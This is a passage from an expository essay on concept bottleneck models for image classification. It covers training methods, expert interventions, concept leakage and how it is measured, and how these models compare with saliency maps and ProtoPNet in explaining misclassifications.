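Concept bottleneck models avoid this guesswork by using attributes that people chose and named in advance. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a network that first predicts the attributes and then predicts the class from those predictions alone. They tested it on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing color and beak shape. They also tested it on 36,369 knee X-rays, labeled with ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs, and a grade from 0 to 3 for arthritis severity.

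There are three ways to train such a model. Independent training trains the network to predict the attributes and separately fits a rule that predicts the class from the true attributes. Sequential training fits the rule to the network's predicted attributes instead. Joint training fits the network and the rule together, balancing errors in the attributes against errors in the class. The table compares all three with an ordinary network. The knee figures are root mean square errors, measured in grades.

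| Training | Error in knee grade | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knees but clearly reduced it on the birds. It helped when the researchers planted a spurious cue by pasting each species onto its own kind of background, then swapped the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the birds in that test, and the bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50%. An attribute such as a black wing occurs in many species, and therefore on many backgrounds, which weakens its link with any one background.

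An error in such a model comes from a wrong attribute or a wrong rule. Suppose a bottleneck model labels the octopus "eel". It predicts 0.1 for "suckers", 0.9 for "long thin body" and 1 for "sea floor". The score for "octopus" is three times the suckers value plus the sea-floor value, or 1.3. The score for "eel" is twice the long-body value plus the sea-floor value, or 2.8. Changing "suckers" to its true value of 1 raises the octopus score to 4.0. Changing "long thin body" to 0 instead lowers the eel score to 1.0. Either change corrects the label, so the error depended on both attributes being wrong.

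Now suppose the rule gives "sea floor" a weight of 5 for "eel". Even with every attribute correct, "octopus" gets 4 and "eel" gets 5. Correcting the attributes can't help, because the fault is in the rule, and the weights show where. If two species share every attribute on the list, neither correcting the attributes nor changing the rule can distinguish them.

### What happens when people correct attributes

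Koh and colleagues simulated an expert who corrects the model's attributes during testing, which they call an intervention. On the knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten findings lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird models also improved substantially, but only after the expert corrected several groups of attributes, such as all the wing colors. The researchers picked the groups at random, so many corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird. They also assumed the expert never makes a mistake.

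Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, report that the knee model with independent training had an error of 0.44 with predicted findings and 0.16 when the same rule received the true ones. Most of the error therefore came from wrong findings, not from the rule. This would be hard to learn from heatmaps, however many were examined.

Later models have made corrections more effective. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that with its training penalty, accuracy on birds rose steadily as more groups of attributes were corrected. But Koh and colleagues had already found that replacing the predicted findings with the true ones slightly increased the error in a joint model trained with too little weight on the attributes. The rule had apparently learned to use the predicted numbers for something other than the attributes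 they were named for.

### Numbers that carry more than their names

This problem is called concept leakage. Margeloiu and colleagues demonstrated it by training knee models with only one finding each. A rule given the true value of that finding predicted the grade with an error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the finding. Jointly trained models, which had only their own prediction of the same finding, had errors of 0.44 to 0.50. Their predictions could be more useful than the true values only if they also contained other information about the grade. Independently trained models did about as well as the rule using true values, so the researchers recommend independent training.

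In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed that information can leak even when a network is trained to predict the attributes separately from the final task. They trained a network to predict whether a handwritten digit was a four and whether it was a five, using only images of other digits, so the correct answer was always no. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only these two predictions. It was right 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if no information had leaked.

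The information was in the size of the scores. A nine looks more like a four than a zero does, so a nine might score 0.2 for "four" and a zero 0.01. Both scores round to "no", but a rule can use the difference between them. Rounding every score to yes or no removes much of this information, though Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no attributes could together capture a good deal about the images.

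Leakage weakens the octopus explanation. If the number named "suckers" also reflects the texture of the sea floor, changing it from 0.1 to 1 alters both. The label may become correct, which shows that the number mattered, but not that the model had missed the suckers. The model's accuracy would not reveal the leakage either. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that stored the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" because this helped it predict "male".

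Models may also predict an attribute without using the part of the image it describes. Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps for single attributes and found that the map for "wing pattern" highlighted the entire bird, while none of the three methods they tried highlighted the legs for "leg color". *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) likewise found that models could predict an attribute of a part without seeing that part. This evidence depends on saliency maps, which Margeloiu and colleagues admit may be unsuited to the task.

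However, the bird data offers a plausible reason. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes, so a network could learn to recognise the species first and then fill in its usual attributes. If such a network mistook a crow for a raven, it would report a raven's beak and tail, and these consequences of the error would look like its causes.

### The argument over leakage in 2026

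Researchers still disagree about how much leakage matters. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some of it is necessary. Lists of attributes are nearly always incomplete, and a model limited to the listed attributes will be inaccurate. For example, a reptile classifier without the attribute "scales" has to get that information another way. The paper calls leakage benign if the model remains accurate and still responds properly to corrections, and it proposes training models to predict the right class when all their attributes are correct.

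Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, reply that people rarely correct everything. A model may have hundreds of attributes, and a user will check only a few. They define the harm of correcting a set $S$ of attributes as the change in average loss:

$$\eta(S) = R_S - R_\varnothing$$

Here $R_S$ is the loss after the corrections and $R_\varnothing$ is the loss before them. The paper proves that this harm can be arbitrarily large, even in models that come arbitrarily close to meeting the proposed conditions for benign leakage. The proof concerns models with a side channel, an extra set of unnamed numbers that are also used to predict the class. Correcting an attribute while leaving the side channel unchanged can give the rule a combination of inputs that it handles badly.

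The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. In experiments, harm was greater when the list of attributes was incomplete, and training for the case where every attribute is correct did not reliably prevent it. The harm became much smaller and less frequent when Verghese and colleagues also penalised any single correction that increased the loss. In an ordinary leaky model, then, a failed correction proves little about the cause of an error. If the octopus still gets the label "eel" after we correct "suckers", the model's failure to detect suckers may still have been part of the cause.

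Leakage is also hard to measure. One common score, which *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses, is how much more a predicted attribute reveals about the class than its true value does. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an ordinary bottleneck model scored 0.052, a variant called ProbCBM scored 0.108, and another variant, ECBM, scored 0.002. ECBM's score is low, but the model predicts the class from the image rather than from its attributes, so it doesn't need them to carry extra information. Its attributes could be free of leakage and still have nothing to do with its errors.

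*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a test that is harder to misinterpret. The test shuffles the attribute labels among the training images, so that the labels are unrelated to the picture or the class, and retrains the model. Any accuracy beyond chance must then come from leakage. A label-free model, whose attributes do not come from human annotators, leaked strongly in the paper's tests, while the paper's own model showed no sign of leakage. Leakage is therefore not inevitable in this family of models, and each model has to be checked for it.

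### Beside a saliency map

Both families have an advantage over the usual heatmap in explaining why a model chose the wrong class rather than the right one, because they list the evidence for every class in units that can be added and compared. A signed difference map can do the same for regions, but someone has to make it, whereas these models' lists already contain the comparison. People won't necessarily use the comparison well, though. In the HIVE study, participants accepted more than half of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions.

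The gap is wider in identifying features. A heatmap marks the octopus's arms, but the viewer has to guess what the network detected there. ProtoPNet also shows an example that the arms resembled, which narrows the guess, and a concept bottleneck model's output can show that it detected a long thin body and no suckers. This extra information matters most when a classifier confuses similar-looking classes, because location explains least in those cases. However, the list of concepts is also most likely then to lack the one that separates the two classes.

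Inherently interpretable models have less of an advantage in faithfulness over saliency maps than their name suggests. The final sum is exact in ProtoPNet, in a bottleneck model with a linear rule and no side channel, and in a class activation map. But people can misinterpret the terms in that sum, whether they are shown as a picture of a wing, the word "suckers" or a bright patch on the sea floor. This is easiest to check in bottleneck models, because anyone can change an attribute and see what the model does, without altering the photograph and worrying about whether it still looks natural.

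Saliency maps have the large practical advantage that they can be applied to a classifier that is already trained. A concept bottleneck can't be trained until someone labels the attributes or obtains them from another model, and ProtoPNet needs its own training procedure. Neither can explain an error that VGG-16 has already made. Training a ProtoPNet on the same photographs would produce a different classifier, which might label the octopus correctly or get it wrong for another reason.
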